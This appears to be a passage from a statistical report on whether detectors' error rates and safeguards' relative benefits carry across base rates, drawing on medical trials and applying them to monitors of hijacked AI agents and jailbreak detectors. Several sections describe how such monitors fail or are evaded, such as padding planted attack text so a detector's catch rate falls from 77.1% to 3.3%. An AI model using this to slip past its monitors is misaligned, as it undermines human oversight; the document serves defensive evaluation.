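At those odds ratios, a test with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate where the disease is common would have a detection rate of about 73% and a false-positive rate of about 2.4% where it is rarer. If 2% of people had the disease, precision would be 38%, compared with the 25% implied by the original rates.

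Individual tests vary widely around the average. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend. For one type of CT scan for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% where a quarter of patients had a clot to 98% where 82% did, while specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

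These comparisons don't show that prevalence itself changes a test's accuracy. Hospitals with a high prevalence often see patients whom other doctors have already selected, so both the sick and the healthy differ from those in a general practice. In that case, prevalence mainly reflects which patients were tested. The studies also provide little evidence about very rare conditions, since half of the 552 meta-analyses had a median prevalence between about 12% and 41%.

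The false-positive rate can also be higher in use than in an evaluation if researchers chose healthy cases that were unusually easy to classify. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. In the general population, where 10% have an infection, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%. A positive result in that population means a 50% chance of infection, while the first study's rates would suggest 78%.

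### One sepsis model in several hospitals

Hospitals that use the same software offer a closer comparison. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each health system, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of cases.

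| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 7.1% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

False alarms were least common where sepsis was rarest. Applying Michigan's detection and false-alarm rates to MetroHealth's patients would predict a precision of about 6%, less than a third of the actual precision. But prevalence can't fully explain the difference, because Oregon had more sepsis than Michigan and fewer false alarms.

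The required score varied so much that a hospital copying another's threshold would get quite a different detection rate. Some of this variation may come from the software, since each hospital system used a version fine-tuned on its own past patients.

University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises an earlier study of the model, which covered more than 800,000 visits across nine hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. If so, a hospital whose patients without sepsis are sicker could have more false alarms than another hospital with the same amount of sepsis.

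### Labelling errors that look like missed attacks

Labelling errors alone can also make a detection rate appear to fall. Suppose a detector always catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless sessions. Human labellers recognise every attack but also mislabel 1% of harmless sessions as attacks, independently of the detector.

If half the sessions are attacks, the measured detection rate is 89%, close to the truth. If 1% are attacks, about half of the sessions labelled as attacks are really harmless, and the measured rate drops to 46%. If one in a thousand is an attack, it drops to 9%. The measured rate falls, even though the detector has not changed, because the detector correctly does not flag most of the mislabelled sessions and each of these counts as a missed attack.

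Developers who use language models as judges should expect this problem, because a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would count as good in most tests. The definition of a failure can also affect the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model's discrimination and precision varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

### Harmless sessions in the hijacked-agent study

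In AI, the clearest evidence about harmless cases comes from detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested after auditing other evaluations. Their main test used AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. One detector combined the names of the tools an agent used with features such as session length, and it ranked attacks above harmless sessions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.879.

At its threshold, this detector caught 77.1% of attacks. Its false-positive rate depended heavily on whether the harmless sessions were ordinary ones or "hard negatives", which are easy to mistake for attacks.

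| Harmless sessions | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Precision changes threefold depending on which harmless sessions are chosen, even when the attack rate stays the same. A developer who looked only at the attack rate would miss this difference.

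None of these precisions exceeds 50%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a paper on predicting violence by defendants awaiting trial, uses Bayes' rule to derive how far the detection rate must exceed the false-positive rate for most flags to be correct. At a base rate of 2%, the detection rate must be at least 49 times the false-positive rate for half the flags to be correct. In the middle row, it is only four times the false-positive rate.

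The precisions at 2% are calculations that assume fixed detection and false-positive rates. Abbasi and colleagues didn't run the detectors on traffic with that share of attacks, so they didn't test whether the rates would hold.

Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that detection rates might not hold. They hid a growing share of the tool names to imitate a company whose agents use tools absent from the training data. When every name was hidden, the combined detector's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and the rate for a neural network that read the sequence of tools rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Training this network with some tool names randomly hidden kept its false-positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0%, so developers can prevent some of these detector failures if they anticipate them.

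Attackers can lower the detection rate too. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's planted text cut the combined detector's detection rate from 77.1% to 3.3%, because the detector relied partly on the length of tool outputs. The researchers didn't check whether the longer attacks would still work on the agents.

### Transfer to a second benchmark

On AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded sessions from several AI models, the trained detectors had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. At its old threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The same kinds of detector reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the sessions contained usable signals.

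Some of those signals arose by accident from how the benchmarks were made. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless session. A detector that learns such cues can score very well on the benchmark and be useless elsewhere.

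AlignmentCheck, a published monitor from Meta that was trained on neither benchmark, did much better. It uses a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Abbasi and colleagues caution that these scores may be higher than they would be on a new benchmark, because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo.

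| Monitor and benchmark | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% |

With Claude, the detection rate is nearly identical on AgentDojo and AgentDrift, but the false-positive rate is eight times as high on AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, a security team that had tested only on AgentDojo would expect about two false alarms for every true one, but would get about 18 on sessions like AgentDrift's.

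### Jailbreak detectors at strict limits

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found that false-positive rates also changed when detectors moved from carefully prepared prompts to real ones. It tested five detectors on four small open models and twelve families of attack. Four of them detect jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) from the model's internal activity, and a simpler one flags unusual text.

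The researchers set each threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and used the same thresholds on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real users' prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Setting a threshold with only 200 prompts could by chance raise the rate to about 9%, but most results were higher.

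These results go in the opposite direction to the average for medical tests. The curated prompts were less likely to cause false alarms than real users' prompts, much as was true of the orthopaedic patients compared with the general population. So a developer can't assume that a harmless case will be less likely to cause a false alarm in deployment just because attacks are rarer there.

Adjusting the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks. For MTK on Llama 2, setting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered the false-positive rate from 23.6% to 5.4%, but it also lowered the average detection rate across attack families from 96.5% to 57.0%. If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, precision would rise from 4% to about 10%, still below the 16% implied by the original test.

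A 5% false-positive rate is still high for a product that receives millions of harmless prompts. When the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.962 but caught only 17.4% of attacks at that limit.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate for a particular attack. On Llama 2, at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, MTK caught 11.4% of one family of attacks that add a special string to a request. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. The attack prompts had very similar scores, just below the first threshold, so a modest shift in the scores of real attacks could move the detection rate from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

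### Attacks that change over time

A detector with a fixed threshold can also become less accurate because people invent new attacks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

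The detection rate fell only from 99.8% to 94.5%, but misses became more than 27 times as common. The dates are partly artificial, since the researchers sampled many of the jailbreaks each day according to their popularity on a website. They also studied only reusable jailbreaks written by people and assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector.

Retraining the detector every week on its own decisions prevented most of this decline. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining cut misses from 4% to 0.3% without new human labels. The researchers warn that the method works only when attacks change gradually, because a detector can't learn from new attacks that it labels as harmless.

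Retraining of this kind does depend on the base rate. About one in six queries in the dataset is a jailbreak. At that rate, the retrained detector's error rates imply that about 0.5% of the queries it labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless. If only one query in a thousand were a jailbreak, half of the queries it labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless. The detector might then learn to flag ordinary requests, and an experiment with so many jailbreaks can't measure that risk.

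### People who rarely find anything

Human reviewers may miss a larger share of targets simply because targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects on a screen. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of images did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

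Later experiments gave conflicting evidence about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests they were pressing the "no" button out of habit. But Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in more complex searches, such as simulated baggage screening, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Wolfe's group also found that false alarms fell as misses rose. People seem to demand more evidence before they report a rare target, which is like raising a detector's threshold.

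Some studies of radiologists may have found no effect of prevalence because of what they measured. David Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the prevalence of abnormalities in chest X-rays between 2% and 28% and found no significant change in the area under the ROC curve. That measure describes how well readers rank images, so it can stay constant even if they report a smaller share of the abnormalities present.

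Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured missed cancers directly. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. This is strong evidence that the cases themselves didn't cause the difference, though the radiologists may also have concentrated harder in the later session because they knew they were in a study. Test sets don't always make readers look better, since radiologists in another study by Gur and colleagues (2008) read mammograms more accurately in the clinic than in the laboratory.

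People who approve an AI agent's actions or check its transcripts may have the same problem, since nearly everything they see will be harmless. The effect could be much larger or smaller for them, because reading a transcript is a different task from searching an image.

A language model acting as a judge has no obvious way to develop this habit if it grades each transcript in a new conversation. It might develop it if it grades many transcripts together or if its instructions mention how rare failures are. Developers could check by putting the same failures into two kinds of batches, one where half the transcripts are failures and one where only one in a hundred is.

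### The case for treating the rates as stable

Many people who use Bayes' rule acknowledge these problems but consider them manageable. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* says readers should treat sensitivity and specificity as inherently stable for practical purposes, although study design and the choice of patients can make them vary. On this view, poor sampling causes the problems, and testing on the right cases with a fixed threshold solves them.

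Some tests do have stable rates. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay* reviewed a genetic test for a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The test's sensitivity was 99% and its specificity 96% in studies where fewer than 15% of samples were positive, compared with 97% and 95% in studies where more than 15% were. This fits the explanation of the spectrum effect, because a test that looks for a particular gene has fewer borderline cases than one that judges the severity of an illness.

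Similar evidence exists for AI detectors when the setting changes only slightly. Abbasi and colleagues found no clear change in AUROC on 35 new tasks where agents used familiar tools. The threshold for their simplest detector, which ignored tool names, remained suitable in four of five new domains. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds carried over better between two collections of real users' prompts than from curated prompts to real ones. In medicine, *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that machine-learning models performed more consistently across a hospital's departments than scores based on fixed rules.

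The detection rate holds only if the threshold stays fixed. A team that can review only a certain number of alerts may adjust the threshold to keep the number of alerts constant. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds this way in new domains, using 200 unlabelled sessions. In a later calculation for a 2% attack rate, their sequence model's detection rate fell to between 12% and 27%. The original alert rate came from a test in which about half the sessions were attacks, so it was a poor guide to how many alerts to expect when attacks were rare.

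These results support assuming a fixed false-positive rate only when the harmless test cases came from a similar deployment. The false-positive rate is easier to check in deployment than the detection rate.

### An experiment to test whether the rates hold

A convincing test would run one detector at a fixed threshold in several deployments with different attack rates. Reviewers would label the flagged sessions and a random sample of the unflagged ones, without knowing which had been flagged. Labelling only the flagged sessions would leave out the attacks that the detector missed. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* simulated a screening trial in which missed cases counted as healthy, and found that this inflated the observed sensitivity by 14% for a single test.

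When attacks are rare, estimating a detector's detection rate in deployment would require labeling a large sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose a deployment has a million sessions, of which 1,000 are attacks, and the detector catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless sessions. The 989,210 unflagged sessions then include 200 missed attacks, or about one in 4,900. Reviewers would need to label roughly 49,000 unflagged sessions to find ten missed attacks, and the estimated detection rate would still have a standard error of about five percentage points. Sampling high-scoring unflagged sessions more often, and weighting the results to correct for this, would reduce the work, provided that most missed attacks score just below the threshold.

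Researchers could also plant known attacks in live traffic, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. This would measure the detection rate for those attacks with much less effort and show whether human reviewers miss more of them when they are rare. It wouldn't show whether real attackers use attacks that are harder to detect.

The researchers would then need to compare similar attacks and similar harmless sessions across the deployments. If the detector's rates differed overall but matched within each kind of case, reweighting the test results by kind of case would be enough. If the detector still caught fewer attacks of the same kind where attacks were rarer, Bayes' rule with the test's rates would give the wrong forecast even with an accurate base rate.

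## Whether a safeguard's relative benefit holds when baseline risk changes

Medicine has by far the most evidence on this question, because researchers have run thousands of trials of similar treatments in groups with different risks. That evidence may not settle the question for AI. In the cholesterol trials discussed below, the highest yearly risk is about seven times the lowest, whereas GPT-5.4's failure rates on challenging prompts were 61 to 1,234 times its rates in use. A measure that looks stable over a sevenfold range could change a lot over a thousandfold one. Testers also choose prompts to make a model fail, whereas doctors don't recruit patients for their resistance to a drug.

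### Surveys of medical meta-analyses

Schmid, Lau and colleagues (1998), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of the Control Rate*, examined 115 meta-analyses. They counted how often each measure changed significantly with the control group's risk, using a model that allows for noise in the estimate of that risk. The risk difference did so in 31% of meta-analyses, the odds ratio in 14% and the risk ratio in 13%. Ordinary regression, which doesn't allow for this noise, gave about twice as many significant relations.

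Three later studies also favoured the ratios:

- Engels, Schmid and colleagues (2000), in *Heterogeneity and Statistical Significance in Meta-Analysis*, compared odds ratios with risk differences in 125 meta-analyses. Both often varied between trials by more than chance would explain, but risk differences usually varied more.
- Deeks (2002), in *Issues in the Selection of a Summary Statistic for Meta-Analysis*, found in 551 systematic reviews that risk ratios and odds ratios were about equally consistent, and both more consistent than risk differences. In a second sample of 114 meta-analyses, treatments meant to prevent a bad event had the largest absolute benefit where that event was most common, as a constant risk ratio predicts.
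- Furukawa, Guyatt and Griffith (2002), in *Can We Individualize the "Number Needed to Treat"?*, asked which pooled measure best predicts the benefit for new patients whose baseline risk is known. The ratios did better than the risk difference.

These results give a developer a reason not to carry over a risk difference, but much less reason to trust either ratio, because a meta-analysis with few trials will often miss a real change in the ratio as baseline risk changes. In Schmid and colleagues' sample, significant relations between treatment effect and baseline risk were more common in meta-analyses with at least ten trials.

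### Why less variation may be an artefact

In *Is the Risk Difference Really a More Heterogeneous Measure?*, Poole, Shrier and VanderWeele (2015) challenged the case against the risk difference on the grounds that statistical tests detect variation in some measures better than in others.

The size of this problem is easy to calculate for a hypothetical safeguard tested in two settings, one with a baseline risk of 2% and the other with a baseline risk of 20%. Each setting has 1,000 cases with the safeguard and 1,000 without it.

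| What the safeguard really does | Failure rates with it | Measure that varies | Chance that a test detects the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves failures everywhere | 1% and 10% | Risk difference | Over 99% |
| Removes one percentage point everywhere | 1% and 19% | Risk ratio | 37% |

In each row, one measure is constant. But a researcher who tested many safeguards of both kinds would find significant variation in the risk difference far more often than in the risk ratio, because with only ten or twenty failures in 1,000 cases, the difference can be estimated precisely but the ratio can't.

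Comparing how much the measures vary, instead of counting significant tests, can also be misleading because the measures use different scales. When 80% of cases have the outcome without treatment, odds ratios of 2 and 6 correspond to risk ratios of 1.11 and 1.20. The odds ratios differ threefold and the risk ratios by only 8%, although they describe the same two results. The risk ratios differ so little because, at this baseline, a risk ratio cannot exceed 1.25.

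### The dispute over the odds ratio

Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, called on researchers to stop using the risk ratio. They hold that the odds ratio measures the strength of a treatment alone, while the risk ratio mixes that strength with how common the outcome is. For a baseline risk $p_0$, the two are related by

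$$\text{RR} = \frac{\text{OR}}{1 + p_0(\text{OR}-1)}.$$

If the odds ratio stays fixed, the risk ratio moves towards 1 as the outcome becomes more common. To test this, Doi and colleagues took 140,620 trials from 14,960 meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical reviews. They analysed all the trials together, regardless of which meta-analysis each came from, and found no relation between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was. Among trials with similar odds ratios, the risk ratio changed with how common the outcome was, as the formula relating the two ratios predicts.

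They also show that choosing between the odds ratio and the risk ratio can change a medical decision. In a meta-analysis of hormone treatment for prostate cancer, where death rates ranged from 2% to 59%, the pooled odds ratio was 0.64 and the pooled risk ratio was 0.75. They calculate that doctors would need to treat 58 patients to prevent one death based on the odds ratio, or 80 based on the risk ratio. They give the baseline risk as 10%, but these numbers fit a baseline of 5%. At 10%, they would be about 30 and 40. At either baseline, the two forecasts differ by about a third, and the example doesn't show which is right.

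Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR “portable” in meta-analysis?*, replied that pooling unrelated trials can hide a pattern inside each meta-analysis. They calculated the rank correlation between the odds ratio and baseline risk within each of 40,243 Cochrane meta-analyses. The correlation was above 0.5 or below −0.5 in nearly half of them, and most of the correlations were negative. They also warned that people read odds ratios as risk ratios.

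Xiao and colleagues' correlations are much weaker evidence than they appear. They included meta-analyses with as few as three studies, and with three to five studies, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.5 in 33% to 42% of cases. Chance can't explain why most of the correlations were negative, but noise in the baseline can, because it creates the false slope derived earlier. In the earlier example with a constant odds ratio, 100 cases per side and failures falling from 10% to 5%, the expected correlation is about −0.33. Xiao and colleagues also added 0.5 to every count in trials with a zero count. A trial with no events in its control group then gets both a very low baseline and an exaggerated odds ratio, which adds to the negative correlation.

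In *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), Doi and colleagues stand by their position, replying that the odds ratio and risk ratio measure different things, so the gap between them matters only to someone who misreads one as the other. They recommend doing the analysis with odds ratios, then converting the result to risks for interpretation.

Xiao, Chu and colleagues published a second reply, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021), based on 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses. They call Doi and colleagues' argument circular, because it assumes a constant odds ratio and then shows that the risk ratio varies. Assuming a constant risk ratio makes the odds ratio vary instead. If a safeguard has a constant risk ratio of 0.25, its odds ratio is 0.248 at a baseline risk of 1% and 0.063 at 80%. Xiao and colleagues point to meta-analyses where the risk ratio is stable and the odds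 ratio isn't, and conclude that neither is stable everywhere.

Another argument for the odds ratio, which *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats from Doi and colleagues, is that a single odds ratio can apply at widely different baselines, whereas a single risk ratio cannot because it is bounded. This matters little for a safeguard that only reduces failures, since a risk ratio below 1 never predicts a failure rate above 100%. The argument also concerns the odds ratio among cases of similar risk, not the overall odds ratio that trials usually report.

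Xiao and colleagues have the stronger logical argument, because no formula can show which measure stays constant for real treatments. But their raw correlations are weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of meta-analyses. Schmid and colleagues' 14% comes from a much smaller sample, but it is probably a fairer estimate of how often researchers can detect a real change in the odds ratio.

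### A migraine drug examined more closely

Xiao and colleagues recommend a model like the corrected regression described earlier. They applied it to 20 trials of the migraine drug sumatriptan that measured headache relief within two hours. After the correction, the correlation between the log odds ratio and the baseline log-odds was −0.68 (95% interval −0.91 to −0.14), so noise does not fully explain it. The estimated odds ratio was 6.73 where 10% of patients improved on a placebo and 2.56 where 43% did.

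The table converts these odds ratios into the share of patients who improve with the drug and compares that share with forecasts that keep one pooled measure constant.

| Forecast | 10% improve on placebo | 43% improve on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 43% | 66% |
| Constant odds ratio, 3.48 | 28% | 72% |
| Constant ratio of patients who improve, 2.05 | 21% | 88% |
| Constant risk difference, 30 points | 40% | 73% |
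| Constant ratio of patients who do not improve, 0.58 | 48% | 67% |

The odds ratio performs poorly at the low baseline, and the ratio of improvements performs worse than the odds ratio at both baselines. The risk difference performs much better, although it did poorly in the surveys. The last row is calculated from the pooled results because Xiao and colleagues did not test that measure. Its values are within five percentage points of the fitted model at both baselines.

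The pattern is simpler when we count the headaches that persist. Across this range of baselines, the fitted model estimates that sumatriptan relieves 36% to 42% of the headaches that would have continued on a placebo. That fits Mindel Sheps's rule of comparing failures when a treatment prevents them. One drug can't establish the rule, but this example shows that whether the risk ratio varies may depend on which outcome the researchers counted.

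Researchers can report the effect at the baseline that interests the reader. *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids* does this for materials that help patients understand the probabilities of medical outcomes. If half of patients would know these probabilities without the materials, its fitted curve predicts a risk ratio of 1.4, so 70% would know them with the materials.

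### When assuming a constant effect gives better forecasts

A model that assumes a constant ratio can be slightly wrong and still predict better than a more flexible one. Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk*, studied this with simulated trials of 4,250 patients, about 785 of whom had the bad outcome. They compared a model with a constant odds ratio to one whose log odds ratio changed linearly with predicted risk.

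| True effect | Typical error, constant odds ratio | Typical error, changing odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Constant odds ratio | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Odds ratio changes steadily with risk | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |

A model that lets the odds ratio vary with baseline risk, when it is in fact constant, makes smaller errors in predicted absolute benefit than a model that assumes a constant odds ratio when it varies. Using the data to choose between the two models did not always prevent the larger errors. Under one set of conditions where the odds ratio changed strongly, a standard selection rule still chose the constant model in 23% of simulated trials.

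Rekkas and colleagues also analysed GUSTO-I, a real trial that compared two clot-dissolving drugs in 30,510 heart-attack patients, 2,128 of whom died within 30 days. They predicted each patient's risk from age, blood pressure and other characteristics. A constant odds ratio described the results about as well as the flexible models, even with this much data. They cite other treatments whose relative benefit does vary with baseline risk, but not always in the same direction. Vitamin A has a larger relative benefit for infants at lower risk of a lung disease, while the drug metformin has a larger relative benefit for people at higher risk of diabetes.

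### The cholesterol trials

Karungi, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention*, found that the relative effect of cholesterol-lowering drugs changed greatly with the rate of cardiovascular events. They combined 17 trials in 105,879 people, few of whom already had cardiovascular disease. The outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease, and its yearly rate in the placebo groups ranged from 0.52% to 3.78%.

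To compare stronger and weaker drugs, the researchers expressed each result per 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol. The estimated relative reduction in events was 36% where the placebo rate was 1% a year and 13% where it was 3%. The absolute reductions were therefore nearly the same, at 0.36 and 0.39 percentage points a year. The number of people who needed treatment for five years to prevent one event did not differ significantly with baseline risk (p = 0.361).

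Five of the trials illustrate the trend. The ratios in the table are calculated from the event counts, without adjusting for how much each drug lowered cholesterol.

| Trial and participants | Yearly placebo rate | Events on placebo | Events on drug | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPRIEVE, people with HIV | 0.54% | 107 of 3,881 | 67 of 3,888 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| JUPITER, people with signs of inflammation | 0.93% | 157 of 8,901 | 83 of 8,901 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
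| WOSCOPS, middle-aged men | 2.27% | 366 of 3,293 | 272 of 3,302 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| SHARP, people with kidney disease | 3.00% | 680 of 4,620 | 603 of 4,650 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| PROSPER, people aged 70 to 82 | 3.78% | 200 of 1,654 | 181 of 1,585 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The dispute between Doi and Xiao makes no practical difference here because, as *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* points out, the odds ratio and risk ratio are nearly equal when the risks in both groups are below about 10%. In these trials, both ratios rise towards 1 as baseline risk increases, so neither can be assumed to hold at a different baseline risk.

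Karungi and colleagues regressed the effect on the observed placebo rate and describe no correction for noise in that rate. Their method therefore doesn't guard against the false slope, although they cite a 2024 paper by Murad, Chu and Wang on the need for models that do. But noise is unlikely to explain this result, because it would make the drugs seem to work better at high risk, and the trials show the opposite. The counts also imply that noise accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the log placebo rates.

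The trend appears in the trial results even without dividing them by the cholesterol reduction, a step that could also have created a trend by magnifying the results of weaker drugs. A simple weighted regression on the paper's unadjusted hazard ratios, which compare event rates over time, gives a hazard reduction of about 33% at a placebo rate of 1% and 13% at 3%.

It is less certain that baseline risk causes the trend. The two trials with the highest rates enrolled elderly people and people with kidney disease, who may have cardiovascular events that lowering cholesterol does little to prevent. The trend appeared for heart attacks and strokes but not for cardiovascular deaths. JUPITER's researchers also stopped the trial early, which can exaggerate a benefit. Karungi and colleagues suggest that advanced disease responds less to treatment, and they want records of individual patients to test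 the pattern.

An AI filter could show the same trend if the settings with more failures also had more attacks that it cannot detect, or the reverse trend if those settings had more crude attacks.

### One AI critic at nine baselines

Vasudev and colleagues tested the same agent-interrupting critic with three models on three benchmarks, which allows a small comparison in AI. The ratios below are calculated from their success rates. Each row uses the best of the four variants, which makes the critic look better and means the exact method can differ between rows.

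| Benchmark and model | Failures without critic | Failures with critic | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 29.7% | 29.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 36.0% | 61.5% | 1.71 | 2.84 |
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 43.0% | 45.3% | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 53.3% | 83.3% | 1.56 | 4.37 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 65.6% | 68.9% | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 81.1% | 85.5% | 1.05 | 1.37 |
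| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 83.4% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 85.3% | 84.2% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 94.2% | 91.4% | 0.97 | 0.65 |

Neither ratio would have given a usable forecast for MiniMax. Its risk ratio on HotPotQA implies that 143% of ALFWorld tasks would fail with the critic, which is impossible. Its odds ratio implies 94%, which is ten percentage points too high.

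The odds ratio can also make a small effect look large when most cases fail. For Qwen on ALFWorld, the odds ratio was 0.65, although the critic removed only 3% of the failures.

Baseline risk explains only part of the variation. MiniMax and GLM had similar baselines on HotPotQA, but the critic greatly increased MiniMax's failures and left GLM's unchanged. The GAIA results are noisy because they come from 30 tasks. The critic mostly did harm, so its results give little evidence about whether a working filter has a stable effect. No baseline in the table is below 29%, so these results cannot show what happens where failures are rare.

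### The settings and counts a better test would need

The spread of baseline risks matters more than the number of tests for estimating how a safeguard's effect changes with baseline risk. Suppose the effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, and each test is large enough to make sampling noise negligible. Ten settings spaced evenly in log-odds between baselines of 0.1% and 50% would estimate the slope of the effect against baseline log-odds with a standard error of about 0.07. Ten settings between 20% and 60% would give a standard error of about 0.28. About 180 settings in that narrower range would be needed to match the precision of the ten widely spread ones.

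The odds ratio and risk ratio are almost equal when failures are rare, so only tests with high baselines can show which of them is more stable. Tests with low baselines are also needed to show whether either ratio still applies in ordinary use. Developers should vary the baseline both by changing the model and by changing the difficulty of the requests, as described earlier.

Measuring a safeguard's relative benefit takes many cases when the baseline failure rate is low. At a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 cases would contain about 100 failures without the safeguard. If the safeguard reduced that to 25, testing with and without it on separate samples of that size would give the log odds ratio a standard error of about 0.22. Using the same cases for both tests would reduce the standard error to about 0.17 if all 25 cases that failed with the safeguard had also failed without it. Repeated runs without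 the safeguard are also necessary to account for chance variation.

Researchers would then need to publish four counts for each setting, as in this hypothetical result:

| | Fails with safeguard | Succeeds with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without safeguard** | 25 | 75 |
| **Succeeds without safeguard** | 5 | 99,895 |

A headline such as "70% fewer failures" is correct here, but it omits the five failures that occurred only with the safeguard. Readers can use the four counts to calculate every measure of benefit, separate recoveries from disruptions, and correct a regression for noise that the two runs share.
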